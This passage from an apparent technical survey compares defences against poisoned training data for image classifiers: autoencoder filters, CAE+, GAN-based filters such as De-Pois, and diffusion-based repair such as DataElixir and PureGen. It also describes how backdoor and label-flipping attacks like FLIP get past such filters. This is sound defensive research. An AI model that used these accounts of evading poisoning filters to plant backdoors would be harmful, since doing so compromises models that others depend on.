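A memory module stores typical codes from the clean data and lets the decoder use only mixtures of them. If the stored codes in the line example run from 0 to 10, the point (100, 100) is reconstructed as (10, 10) at best, with an error of 8,100. Bouman and Heskes accept that this helps but say it severely weakens reconstruction and makes the network harder to train. Medical tests by Cai and colleagues support their caution. A memory module raised AUROC slightly on both sets of chest X-rays but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on BraTS2021.

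A defender can also measure how unusual a point's code is. This catches (100, 100), whose code of 100 is far from the other codes, which lie between 0 and 10. It misses (−98.5, 101.5), whose code is an ordinary 1.5 but whose reconstruction error is 10,000, so a defender would want to use both measures. Both can still miss the same point. If the clean data form two clusters, near (0, 0) and (10, 10), then (5, 5) reconstructs perfectly and its code lies at the centre of all the codes. Measuring how crowded the code space is around each point would catch (5, 5), but Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that neither distances nor densities in the code space always work. Some of their anomalies had codes on the border between two normal classes.

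The defender can also train the autoencoder to reconstruct unusual inputs poorly. In normalised autoencoders, which Bouman and Heskes mention as an exception to their criticism, a low reconstruction error means that the input is likely, so training has to keep the error high wherever clean data is rare. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) develops this idea further.

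Yamaç and colleagues disturb clean images during training, pulling each reconstruction towards the clean original and pushing it away from the disturbed version. On the handwritten digits, this alone raised AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding a second autoencoder inside the code space and two other changes brought it to 0.929. The gains on degraded photographs were much larger. AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.95 for images with rain and from 0.30 to 0.97 for underwater images, although the training disturbances included neither. However, rain and water alter most of the picture, and Yamaç and colleagues did not test small triggers.

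### Flipped labels and the Classification Auto-Encoder

None of these remedies helps against a flipped label, which changes neither the image nor its distance.

Flipped labels alone can create a backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 but none of the images, so a filter that examines only images cannot detect it. The attacker trains models on images that contain the trigger, then chooses label flips that push a model trained on clean images towards the same behaviour. The victim's model misclassified 99.7% of test images with the trigger as the attacker intended, though none of the victim's training images contained it.

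The filter therefore has to use the label. A conditional VAE, the type of model used in *FL-CLEANER* (2025), does this by giving the label to both the encoder and the decoder. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" should then reconstruct badly, though it may still reconstruct well if the latent code alone identifies the sign. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct each sample's features from trusted samples with the same label. They warn that a large distance alone does not prove poisoning.

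Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, added a small classifier that predicts the label from the code. Their Classification Auto-Encoder (CAE) trains the encoder, decoder and classifier together and scores each sample by

**Error(x) = α · RE(x) + (1 − α) · C(x, y)**

where RE is the reconstruction error and C is the classifier's loss on the given label y. They use cross-entropy for C, which is −ln p when the classifier gives label y the probability p. If it gives a stop sign a 99% chance of being "stop" and a 1% chance of being "speed limit", the loss is 0.01 with the right label and 4.6 with the flipped one. They chose α = 0.66, which counts the reconstruction error about twice as much as the classification loss, because it worked reasonably well against all their attacks. In place of a fixed threshold, they fit two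 bell curves to the scores and discard the samples that belong to the higher one.

CAE needs clean training data. For defenders who have none, Razmi and Xiong built CAE+, which trains on the poisoned data. They stop training the CAE early, before its classifier can memorise the wrong labels. At that point the CAE can't yet reconstruct images well, so they train a second, ordinary autoencoder for longer and use its reconstruction error instead. In their main experiments, they trained the CAE for 100 passes through the data and the ordinary autoencoder for 300.

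They tested CAE+ on pairs of classes: two pairs of handwritten digits, two pairs of clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, and airplanes against automobiles from CIFAR-10. The model under attack was a support vector machine, a simple classifier that is easy to poison. The attacks were:

- **Flipping**, which changes only labels.
- **Optimal**, which flips labels and also adjusts pixels to do as much damage as possible.
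- **Semi-optimal**, which adjusts pixels but keeps the labels.
- **Mixed**, an equal combination of the other attacks.

The optimal attack could cut the classifier's accuracy to 60% with 10% poison. After filtering with CAE+, accuracy on the digits 4 and 0 returned almost to its original 99% under every attack. Razmi and Xiong report similar results on the clothing and CIFAR-10 images, where the original accuracies were 88% and 73%. CAE+ beat both a filter based on distance from the class centre and MagNet, an autoencoder filter designed to catch manipulated inputs at test time. MagNet does not use labels and failed against label flipping, but it roughly matched CAE+ when the pixel changes were large.

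Both parts of the score were necessary. Used alone, the ordinary autoencoder missed flipped labels, and a CAE trained on poisoned data did badly against the semi-optimal attack. CAE+ also missed many semi-optimal samples, but the attack had barely changed most of those, and they did little harm.

The claim that CAE+ can train on data with up to 30% poison is based only on the one pair of CIFAR-10 classes tested. In the other tests, poison was at most 10% of the amount of clean data. Razmi and Xiong did not test backdoor attacks, attacks on neural networks or tasks with more than two classes. Telling airplanes from automobiles is also much easier than telling apart dozens of road signs, some of which differ only by a digit.

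Learning from poisoned labels is risky. Dey and Islam checked whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours, and varied only the features used to find the neighbours. Against a FLIP attack that made the classifier mistake dogs for cats, the check had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from a public image model that wasn't trained on them. The classifier in CAE+ also learns from the poisoned labels, and only early stopping keeps it from fitting them. A defender with a trusted set can avoid the problem by training a plain CAE on that set, which Razmi and Xiong recommend when clean data is available.

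Backdoors between similar classes remain difficult to remove even with good features. When Dey and Islam used the public model's features to find and delete suspicious samples, they removed the backdoor completely for trucks and deer. For three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived.

### Training on the suspect data

Mehlman, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, used neither a trusted set nor a reconstruction distance. They poisoned a dataset of one-second recordings of spoken commands, such as "go" and "stop", by adding a clap to 10% of the recordings of one class and relabelling these as another.

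Mehlman and colleagues trained a VAE on all the recordings, including the poisoned ones, but without labels. The VAE therefore can't learn that claps go with a particular label, and nothing in its training pushes it to give poisoned recordings codes like those of the class they have been moved to. The target class should then contain two distinct groups of codes. They split the codes within each class into two clusters, fitted a normal distribution to each cluster, and measured how poorly each distribution described the other cluster. A class with an unusually large mismatch is probably poisoned. Someone then listens to samples from its two clusters, decides which cluster is poisoned, and removes it.

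In the main test, the clusters separated clean from poisoned recordings with 99.5% accuracy. Filtering the training data reduced the trigger's success rate against a speech classifier from 100% to 5% and raised the classifier's clean accuracy from 89% to 91%. The same VAE worked against most of 220 attacks with different classes and triggers. The clusters separated clean from poisoned recordings almost perfectly in about 72% of attacks with the clap and 62% of those with a whistle, which was not in the VAE's training data.

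The method failed when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the source class, because so few recordings didn't form a clear cluster. A reconstruction filter, by contrast, can flag a single poisoned sample. The method also did badly when the target was a class of miscellaneous words, which had several groups of codes even before the attack. Road signs could cause the same problem, since photographs of stop signs in summer and in snow might form two clusters even if none were poisoned.

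*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) instead uses a suspect model, an image encoder that may contain a backdoor, and trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the encoder's codes and a few patches of the original image. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as an airplane, the decoder should produce something unlike the cat, so a large distance between the original and the reconstruction is treated as a sign of an attack. The method does not require clean data, but *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) found that, against a newer attack, DeDe rejected most clean images, and the backdoor still usually worked on the triggered images it let through.

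## Generative adversarial networks as filters

Unlike an autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) has no built-in way to reconstruct a particular photograph. A defender can either search for the generated image closest to the photograph or skip reconstruction and use the discriminator's score.

### The generator and the discriminator

The generator G turns a code z, often a list of 100 random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real, meaning that it came from the training data and not from G. Both networks train on the same quantity:

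**V = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]**

E is an average, over real images x on the left and over random codes z on the right. Training adjusts D to make V large by scoring real images near 1 and generated images near 0. It adjusts G to make V small by generating images that D scores as real.

GAN training often goes wrong, especially with little data. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes both memorisation and mode collapse, in which the generator's output hardly varies with the code. Mode collapse can also occur with plenty of very simple data. In *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) trained a GAN on 100,000 points in a plane, grouped in seven clusters around a circle, and it ended up producing points from only one cluster.

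The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) is a common remedy. Its discriminator gives each image a score, which can be any number, and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. A limit on how steeply the score can change keeps the gap finite. The widest possible gap under this limit is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. This distance still provides a direction for improving G when its images are far from the real ones.

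### Searching for the closest generated image

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, built AnoGAN to find signs of disease in retinal scans. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a similar search on images that an attacker had altered to fool an already trained classifier. Neither method filters training data, but a filter could search in the same way. The generator stays fixed, and for each image x the defender does the following:

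1. Draw a random code z and generate G(z).
2. Compute ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the two images.
3. Work out how the distance depends on each number in z, and change z slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, L.
5. Start again from other random codes, R starts in all, and keep the closest image found.

That image is the reconstruction R(x), and the remaining distance decides whether to discard x.

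AnoGAN takes 500 steps from one starting code. Its score also compares the two images in the discriminator's internal features φ:

**A(x) = 0.9 · Σ|x − G(z)| + 0.1 · Σ|φ(x) − φ(G(z))|**

Schlegl and colleagues trained the GAN on a million small patches from scans of healthy eyes and tested it on 8,192 patches, some of which contained retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89. An autoencoder trained with a discriminator reached only 0.73 because it tended to reproduce the anomalies too. At its best cut-off, AnoGAN detected 73% of the patches with fluid and wrongly flagged 11% of the healthy ones. These results are good, but they relied on a million trusted patches, which few defenders have.

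The search can get stuck at a poor match that any small change to z would make worse. Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect by classifying reconstructions of clean handwritten digits. The classifier got 70% right with 100 steps from a single start, 98% with 10 starts, and 99.7% with 20. In a filter, a stuck search would give a clean image a large distance and cause the filter to discard it.

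Raising the number of search steps from 400 to 1,600 increased accuracy on clean digits from 98.7% to 99.6% but reduced accuracy on altered digits from 93.3% to 90.8%. The longer search had begun to reproduce some of the attacker's noise, much as an autoencoder does when its code is too long.

Samangouei and colleagues also used the remaining distance to detect attacks, with the same rule as a reconstruction filter. This worked well with many steps and starts, but very small changes by the attacker were hard to catch without also flagging many clean images. Most of their tests allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean-label poisoning usually stays within about 0.03 or 0.06, according to *PUREVQ-GAN*, so filtering training data would be harder.

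*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that the search is imprecise even when a perfect match exists, often returning a different image when given one that the generator itself had produced. The paper also notes that Samangouei and colleagues had not shown that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs vary much more than digits do.

The search is also slow. With 200 steps and 10 starts, it took 0.675 seconds per digit on one graphics card of the time, and at that rate filtering 50,000 images would take more than nine hours.

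An encoder that predicts the code in one pass is much faster. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one such method, Efficient-GAN. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) describes another, f-AnoGAN, which trains a WGAN on normal images and then an encoder for it. The encoder and generator together work like an autoencoder whose decoder has learned to produce realistic images.

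### What the generator leaves out

Even a perfect search fails if the generator can't produce anything like the clean image. Haloui and colleagues warn that such gaps in the generator's range increase false positives.

The GAN objective V does not directly penalise a generator that never produces a "yield" sign, as long as the signs it does produce look real. A filter that uses such a generator could discard every "yield" sign in the pool, even though the road-sign team put plenty of them in the trusted set. Autoencoders are less prone to this, because their training penalises every trusted image that they copy badly.

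Generators leave things out in practice. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared photographs of churches with the versions a GAN generated from them, and found that people, cars and fences were missing. Such omissions are easy to overlook because the generated images can still look good on average. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) tried to reconstruct 50,000 images from a GAN's training set, and found that an ordinary GAN struggled with most of them throughout training.

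A defender can check for missing classes by keeping some trusted images out of training and comparing their distances class by class. If all the "yield" signs have large distances, the generator probably can't produce them.

### Using the discriminator's score

The discriminator can score an image in a single pass, without a search of the generator's latent space. However, it is trained only to tell real images from the generator's output, so it may miss poisoned images, which differ from real ones in other ways.

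Let p(x) be how common an image is among real images and q(x) how common it is among generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

**D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))**

An image that is four times as common among real images as among generated ones scores 0.8. Once the generator matches the real data exactly, every real image is equally common in both groups and scores 0.5. A stop sign with a yellow square may be practically absent from both groups, so training does little to determine its score.

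The discriminator may be most useful partway through training. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how this happens. At first the generator produces little more than noise, and the discriminator draws a loose boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the generated images improve, but detection gets worse again as the discriminator's scores approach 0.5.

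It is hard to know when to stop training a GAN filter. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a generator and discriminator together to detect anomalies in surveillance video, and the detector's AUROC swung sharply from one pass through the training data to the next. A defender without known poison couldn't tell which passes produced a good detector. Zaheer and colleagues made the results steadier by retraining the discriminator to tell good reconstructions from bad ones, which came mainly from an early version of the generator, saved before it had learned to reconstruct well. AUROC rose by about 5 points to 0.981.

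In the retinal tests by Schlegl and colleagues, the discriminator's score alone had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.89 for the search. A WGAN's score has a related problem, although it doesn't settle at 0.5. If the generated images matched the real ones exactly, every possible discriminator would give both sets the same average score, so training would no longer favor a good discriminator over a bad one.

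### How De-Pois works

De-Pois, a filter by Chen and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to use a discriminator against poisoned training data. It trains two GANs, one after the other.

The first enlarges the trusted set. It is a conditional GAN, which means that both networks also receive the label y, so the generator can produce a "ship" or a "frog" on request. Its loss, L_cGAN, is V with the label added. The extra network that checks generated images against their labels is the authenticator. Its loss over M generated images is

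**L_A = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln pᵢ**

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to the label that the generator was asked for. For house prices, a regression model takes the authenticator's place and L_A is the mean squared error. The discriminator trains on L_cGAN + L_A and the generator on L_cGAN − L_A. Read literally, minimising L_cGAN − L_A would favour images whose labels the authenticator gets wrong. That is the opposite of what a check on labels should do, so the minus sign may be a slip in the paper.

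The generator produces enough samples to bring the trusted set up to the size of the original training set. When the trusted set starts at 20% of that size, 80% of the enlarged set is synthetic.

De-Pois then trains a conditional WGAN on the enlarged set, with the loss

**L = E[D(G(z)|y)] − E[D(x|y)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂|y)‖ − 1)²]**

The discriminator lowers L by scoring real samples higher than generated ones. In the last term, x̂ is a random blend of a real and a generated sample, and ∇D measures how steeply the score changes at x̂. The term keeps that steepness close to 1, and λ sets the term's weight. After training, De-Pois keeps only the discriminator, scores every sample in the untrusted pool, and discards those below a cut-off calculated from the enlarged trusted set.

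This score is meant to show how well a sample fits the trusted data. A reconstruction distance serves the same purpose, but De-Pois can't compute one because it never reconstructs samples. The score also takes the label into account, so De-Pois can catch flipped labels.

Chen and colleagues call the discriminator a "mimic model" and say it imitates the classifier the defender wants to protect. The name is misleading because the discriminator outputs a score, not a class, and the procedure never compares it with that classifier.

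### How much poison De-Pois catches

Chen and colleagues ran four main tests. The first two used CIFAR-10, one with a clean-label attack and the other with an attack that creates poisoned data with a GAN. In the third, they flipped labels in Fourclass, a set of 862 points in two classes. In the fourth, they altered data on 1,460 house sales to distort a model that predicts prices.

They compared De-Pois only with defences suited to each attack. Deep-kNN checks a sample's label against those of its nearest neighbours. CD is the defence from Steinhardt and colleagues that removes points far from their class centre. DUTI uses trusted samples to find wrong labels, Sever repeatedly removes samples with an unusual influence on training, and TRIM refits a regression model to the samples it predicts best. These are the results with 20% trusted data and one poisoned sample for every five clean ones:

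| Attack | De-Pois accuracy | De-Pois F1 | Other defences (accuracy, F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.923 | Deep-kNN (0.909, 0.939) |
| GAN-made poison, CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.703 | CD (0.636, 0.718) |
| Flipped labels, Fourclass | 0.929 | 0.954 | Sever (0.840, 0.876), DUTI (0.821, 0.911), CD (0.769, 0.837) |
| Regression, house prices | 0.838 | 0.910 | DUTI (0.886, 0.900), Sever (0.863, 0.918), TRIM (0.768, 0.885) |

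According to the abstract, accuracy and F1 both average over 0.9, but across these four attacks they average 0.855 and 0.87. Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the trusted set from 5% to 30%. The highest averages were 0.88 for accuracy and 0.89 for F1, with 30% trusted data.

The share of poison caught is more informative. It can be calculated from accuracy and recall if clean samples count as the positives, which seems likely from most of the figures. With 500 clean house sales and 100 poisoned ones, De-Pois's recall of 0.980 means that it kept 490 of the clean sales. Its accuracy of 0.838 means that it judged about 503 of the 600 sales correctly, so it caught only about 13 of the poisoned ones. Under the same assumption, Sever caught about 64 poisoned sales but discarded 46 clean ones, compared with 10 for De-Pois.

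The same calculation suggests that De-Pois caught about 80% of the flipped labels in Fourclass and 52% of the clean-label poison in CIFAR-10. Deep-kNN caught about 83% of the clean-label poison and discarded only slightly more clean data than De-Pois. The figures for GAN-made poison don't fit this reading, which would mean that De-Pois caught 114 out of 100 poisoned samples.

De-Pois's performance against GAN-made poison also depends on a setting that the attacker uses to balance damage against stealth. Chen and colleagues used a middle value and acknowledge that stealthier poison is harder for both De-Pois and CD to detect.

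Chen and colleagues also tested De-Pois on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using poison crafted with a gradient-based method. Averaged over several poisoning rates, De-Pois's accuracy was 13% higher than CD's and its F1 was 10% higher.

De-Pois's main advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect. In tests, it was clearly the best defence against flipped labels, and it can be used on images and tabular data. But the tests measured only how well it separated poisoned samples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues did not report how often the attacks still worked after filtering, and none of the attacks planted a backdoor with a trigger.

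Adding the authenticator to a plain pair of GANs raised accuracy by at least 0.03, and using a WGAN for the second GAN raised it by at least 0.05. Each change raised F1 by at least 0.03. F1 was 3 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was also lower.

De-Pois is quick to run but slow to train. On a consumer graphics card, it scored 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.108 seconds, about twice as long as CD took. Generating synthetic images took 544 seconds per 500 images, and training the second GAN took 654 seconds per 500. At those rates, the full CIFAR-10 training set with 20% trusted data would take about 30 hours. On the house-price data, the same two steps took 32 and 180 seconds per 500 samples.

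### Tests since 2025

The attacks in the De-Pois tests date from 2019 or earlier. Since 2025, no one appears to have published a test of De-Pois, or of any other GAN filter that discards samples, against stronger recent attacks.

The closest work is a small study, *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (Smutny, 2025), which used simple disturbances and wrong labels on MNIST. Smutny trained a separate discriminator for each digit on 1,000 clean images. When the output was limited to between 0 and 1, a discriminator often gave nearly every image a score of about 0.99, so Smutny removed the limits.

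Wrong labels were easy to spot for some digits and impossible for others. The discriminator for 0s scored real 0s clearly higher than other digits, but the one for 4s gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s. Road signs that differ only by a digit could cause the same problem.

The discriminators caught every disturbed image once the disturbance reached a size of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. These sizes are well above the usual limits for clean-label poison. Smutny also used a very strict cut-off, the average score of clean images, which would flag about half of all clean images if their scores are spread evenly around the average. Smutny recommends discriminators only as a first check alongside other defences.

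*PUREVQ-GAN* tests its defence against three stronger clean-label attacks, Gradient Matching, Narcissus and Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded about 45% of the time without a defence. But it replaces every image with a reconstruction instead of discarding any, and it trains on the poisoned data without a trusted set. An encoder turns each CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of codes, and the network swaps each code for the nearest of 512 learned ones before decoding, which removes details that the learned codes cannot represent.

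The defence seems to work mainly because of the swapping. Without the discriminator the defence still stopped the attacks, but the reconstructions were blurry and the classifier trained on them was less accurate. Ordinary JPEG compression was almost as good at stopping the attacks, with attack success rates of 0% to 1.8%, though on two of the three attacks it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 or 3 points more. *PUREVQ-GAN* gives only an average for how closely its reconstructions match the originals, not separate figures for clean and poisoned images, so its results don't show whether a filter could have separated the two by reconstruction error.

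## Diffusion models: reconstructing from noise, and repairing instead of discarding

To filter with a diffusion model, the defender adds noise to each image in the pool, has the model remove it, and measures how much the image has changed. This avoids the search for a matching code that a GAN requires, and the defender can adjust the bottleneck after training, which an autoencoder does not allow. A diffusion model can also repair poisoned images so the defender can keep them, which is how researchers have mostly used diffusion models against poisoned training data.

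### Adding noise and removing it

The noised version of an image x at step t is

**xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε**

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, with a separate draw for each pixel value. The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, often step 1,000. Early steps barely change the image, and the last leaves almost nothing but noise.

During training, the network receives trusted images with different amounts of noise and learns to predict ε. Reconstruction then works as follows:

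1. Choose a noise level t, draw ε and compute xₜ.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise. The estimate ε̂ gives a guess at the clean image, (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ.
3. Combine the guess with slightly less noise than before, which gives an image at level t − 1.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The model's first guess at the clean image is usually good enough when there is little noise, but blurry when there is a lot, because it averages all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Removing the noise gradually lets the model arrive at a single one of them.

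Because ε is random, the same image can get a different distance each time. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) avoids this by deterministically turning each image into a noisy version and back. A perfect model would return the image unchanged, so any distance comes from the model's errors, which should be larger on unfamiliar images.

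### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Dividing xₜ by √aₜ gives x + r·ε, where r = √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) is the strength of the noise relative to the image. When aₜ is 0.99, r is about 0.1. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is roughly three times the 0.03 that a clean-label attack might add to a pixel. The noise hides much of the attacker's change, and a model trained on clean images hasn't learned to put it back. A larger change, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, would still be visible.

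When aₜ is 0.5, r is 1, so the noise is as strong as the full range of pixel values. The square may now disappear, but the digits on a speed-limit sign may disappear too, and the model could turn a 50 into an 80. The noise level therefore limits how much of the image gets through, much as the length of the code does in an autoencoder. Since the network has trained on every noise level, the defender can try different ones without retraining.

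*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The model's reconstructions of new house numbers resembled the originals with noise up to about step 500 or 600. Its reconstructions of other kinds of image started to look different from the originals after only 100 steps of noise, and were almost unrecognisable by step 400. Above about step 700, the model effectively generated new images, whatever the input.

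It is harder to choose a noise level for detecting faint poison. With heavy noise, every reconstruction differs so much from its original that a small disturbance hardly changes the distance between them, so a filter would have to use low noise levels. But *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) found that at low noise levels the model's error depends heavily on how complex the image is. A model trained on pictures of clothing predicted the noise more accurately in handwritten digits, which it had never seen, than in clothing, because the digits are simpler.

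Goodier and Campbell corrected for this by comparing the error at low noise levels with the error across all levels. The AUROC rose from 0.784 to 1.000 for telling clothing from digits, and from 0.941 to 0.964 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. They did not test the correction on images that differ only by a faint disturbance.

### Combining many reconstructions

Graham and colleagues avoided choosing one noise level by using 100 of them, spread evenly from step 10 to step 1,000. They compared each of the 100 reconstructions with the original in two ways, by mean squared error and by a perceptual distance, which compares features inside an image-recognition network. This gave 200 distances per image, which they combined as

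**score(x) = (1/200) Σₖ (dₖ(x) − mₖ) / sₖ**

where dₖ is one of the distances, and mₖ and sₖ are its mean and standard deviation on clean validation images. Distances grow with the noise level, so without this standardisation the noisiest reconstructions would dominate the score.

They tested the method on 15 combinations of normal and foreign images. These are some of the AUROCs, with those of an ordinary autoencoder for comparison:

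| Normal images | Foreign images | Diffusion | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.979 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.685 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.632 | 0.501 |
| CelebA faces | SVHN house numbers | 1.000 | 0.027 |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 0.974 | 0.750 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the autoencoder almost always rated house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, because simple images are easy to reconstruct. The diffusion model fixed this problem, but it was worse than the autoencoder at detecting that faces were unlike the training data.

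Much of the improvement on house numbers came from the perceptual distance, and using many noise levels does not make up for a poor distance measure. With mean squared error alone, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.402, even with all 100 noise levels. With the perceptual distance alone, it was 0.985. On faces, however, the perceptual distance alone was no better than guessing.

The results were more consistent on medical images. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each of six types of scan, such as chest X-rays and head CTs, and used the other five as foreign images. AUROC was at least 0.993 every time. But a hand X-ray among head scans is much easier to spot than a doctored head scan. The method did only slightly better than guessing on the upside-down images in the table, which are a harder test.

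Le Bellier and Audebert used a diffusion model trained on 8,000 cloud-free satellite images to detect clouds. Its AUROC was 0.851, lower than the 0.883 achieved by average brightness alone. But at a threshold that got 95% of one class right, the diffusion model misjudged 29% of the other class, compared with 42% for brightness.

The method requires a lot of computation. Starting from 100 noise levels and removing noise one step at a time would take 50,500 runs of the network per image. Graham and colleagues used a faster procedure that takes 1 to 100 steps depending on the starting level, for a total of 5,050 runs per image. Filtering a pool of 50,000 images would still take about 250 million runs. Using 25 noise levels instead of 100 reduced this to 1,225 runs per image and lowered AUROC by only 0.006 on average.

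### Evidence from poisoned data

The evidence on diffusion filters for poisoned data is indirect. No one appears to have published a test in which a diffusion model trained on a small trusted set uses reconstruction distance to discard poisoned training samples. Graham and colleagues trained on large clean datasets and tested on foreign images, not on poison. The detector by Yang and colleagues reconstructs samples from a small clean set, but it does not use a diffusion model.

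*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a small trusted set, and it repairs images instead of discarding them. Its diffusion model was trained on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The attacker had added faint disturbances to every training image to make the classifier useless. To repair the images, Wang and colleagues added noise up to step 100 of the diffusion process, removed it with the model, turned 40% of the images grey at random, and added a little more noise.

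Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy averaged 27% across nine attacks, one of them designed to defeat ECLIPSE. After the repairs, it averaged 84%. Part of this gain came from converting images to greyscale and adding extra noise. With these steps but no diffusion model, accuracy averaged 70% on the eight attacks tested this way. When no images were poisoned, the repairs lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%.

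So a model trained on 2,000 images can reconstruct CIFAR-10 well enough for a classifier to learn from the results, at least with moderate noise. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's distances would separate clean images from poisoned ones, because every image in the dataset was poisoned.

Surprisingly, augmenting the clean images by cropping, flipping and rotating them left the defence ineffective against some attacks, so Wang and colleagues trained on copies of the images instead. Doubling the clean set to 8% also unexpectedly lowered average accuracy from 84% to 81%, mainly because accuracy against one attack, SEP, fell from 83% to 66%. This may be because a better diffusion model restores more of the remaining poison along with the image, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

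### Repairing the samples it flags: DataElixir

Replacing a suspect image with its reconstruction is called purification. It lets the defender keep the sample, which matters most when the filter makes mistakes. It can also work without detection, since the defender can repair every image. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) did this with a ready-made diffusion model and reduced the success of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

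Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, combined detection with repair. Their method, DataElixir, relies on a classifier that has already learned the backdoor:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data.
2. Add 150 steps of noise to each image and remove it, five times in a row. Keep the last ten images from each round, 50 in all, and let the classifier label them.
3. If nearly all 50 images keep the original label, treat the sample as clean. If they agree on a different label, treat it as poisoned. If a second label appears at least five times, treat the sample as suspicious.
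4. Find the attacker's target label. Its flagged samples should be unusually numerous, and their new labels should be spread over many classes.
5. Replace flagged images that have the target label with repaired versions, and correct their labels with the help of the 50 predictions and a classifier trained on the data cleaned so far.

For a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the classifier would at first predict "speed limit" because of the square, then "stop sign" once the noise had removed it. DataElixir therefore detects poison by a change in the predicted label and uses distance only to choose which of the 50 images to keep.

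Zhou and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks, usually with 10% of the data poisoned. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, DataElixir caught 97.9% of poisoned samples and flagged 1.3% of clean ones. When 10% of the data is poisoned, these rates give a precision of about 90%. Average attack success fell to 1.5%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. Results were similar for seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet and four on a collection of faces.

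A sample counted as caught if DataElixir changed its label. This measure makes sense for dirty-label attacks, but a clean-label attack leaves the right label in place. In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, DataElixir therefore gave wrong labels to the 93% of poisoned images it caught. Accuracy was still 93.4%, so the harm was small in that test.

These results did not come from a small trusted set. For CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, worked almost as well. One trained only on faces still caught at least about 98% of the poison in five attacks, but it flagged 3% to 7% of clean images and lowered accuracy to between 89.3% and 91.3%. The results from the ImageNet and face models are encouraging for defenders who have to use a model trained on other data.

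DataElixir failed when the diffusion model had been trained on data containing the same trigger. In a test with a BadNets trigger, a small visible pattern like the yellow square, the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after repair, even though DataElixir caught 85% of the poisoned samples. Either the 15% it missed or traces of the pattern in the repaired images were enough to teach the backdoor. The same diffusion model still worked against four attacks with other triggers.

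### Repairing everything: PureGen

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) repairs every training image and leaves its label unchanged, so the defender doesn't need to find the poison. One version uses a diffusion model to add noise to each image, up to about step 75 on CIFAR-10, and then remove it. Bhat and colleagues trained this model on only the first 250 noise steps instead of the usual 1,000. It can't generate convincing images from pure noise, but it removes poison better and keeps accuracy higher than a model trained on all 1,000.

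The other version uses an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number G(x), its energy, which is low for natural-looking images. It changes the image in small steps that lower the energy, with a little random noise η each time:

**x ← x − Δ · ∇G(x) + √(2Δ) · η**

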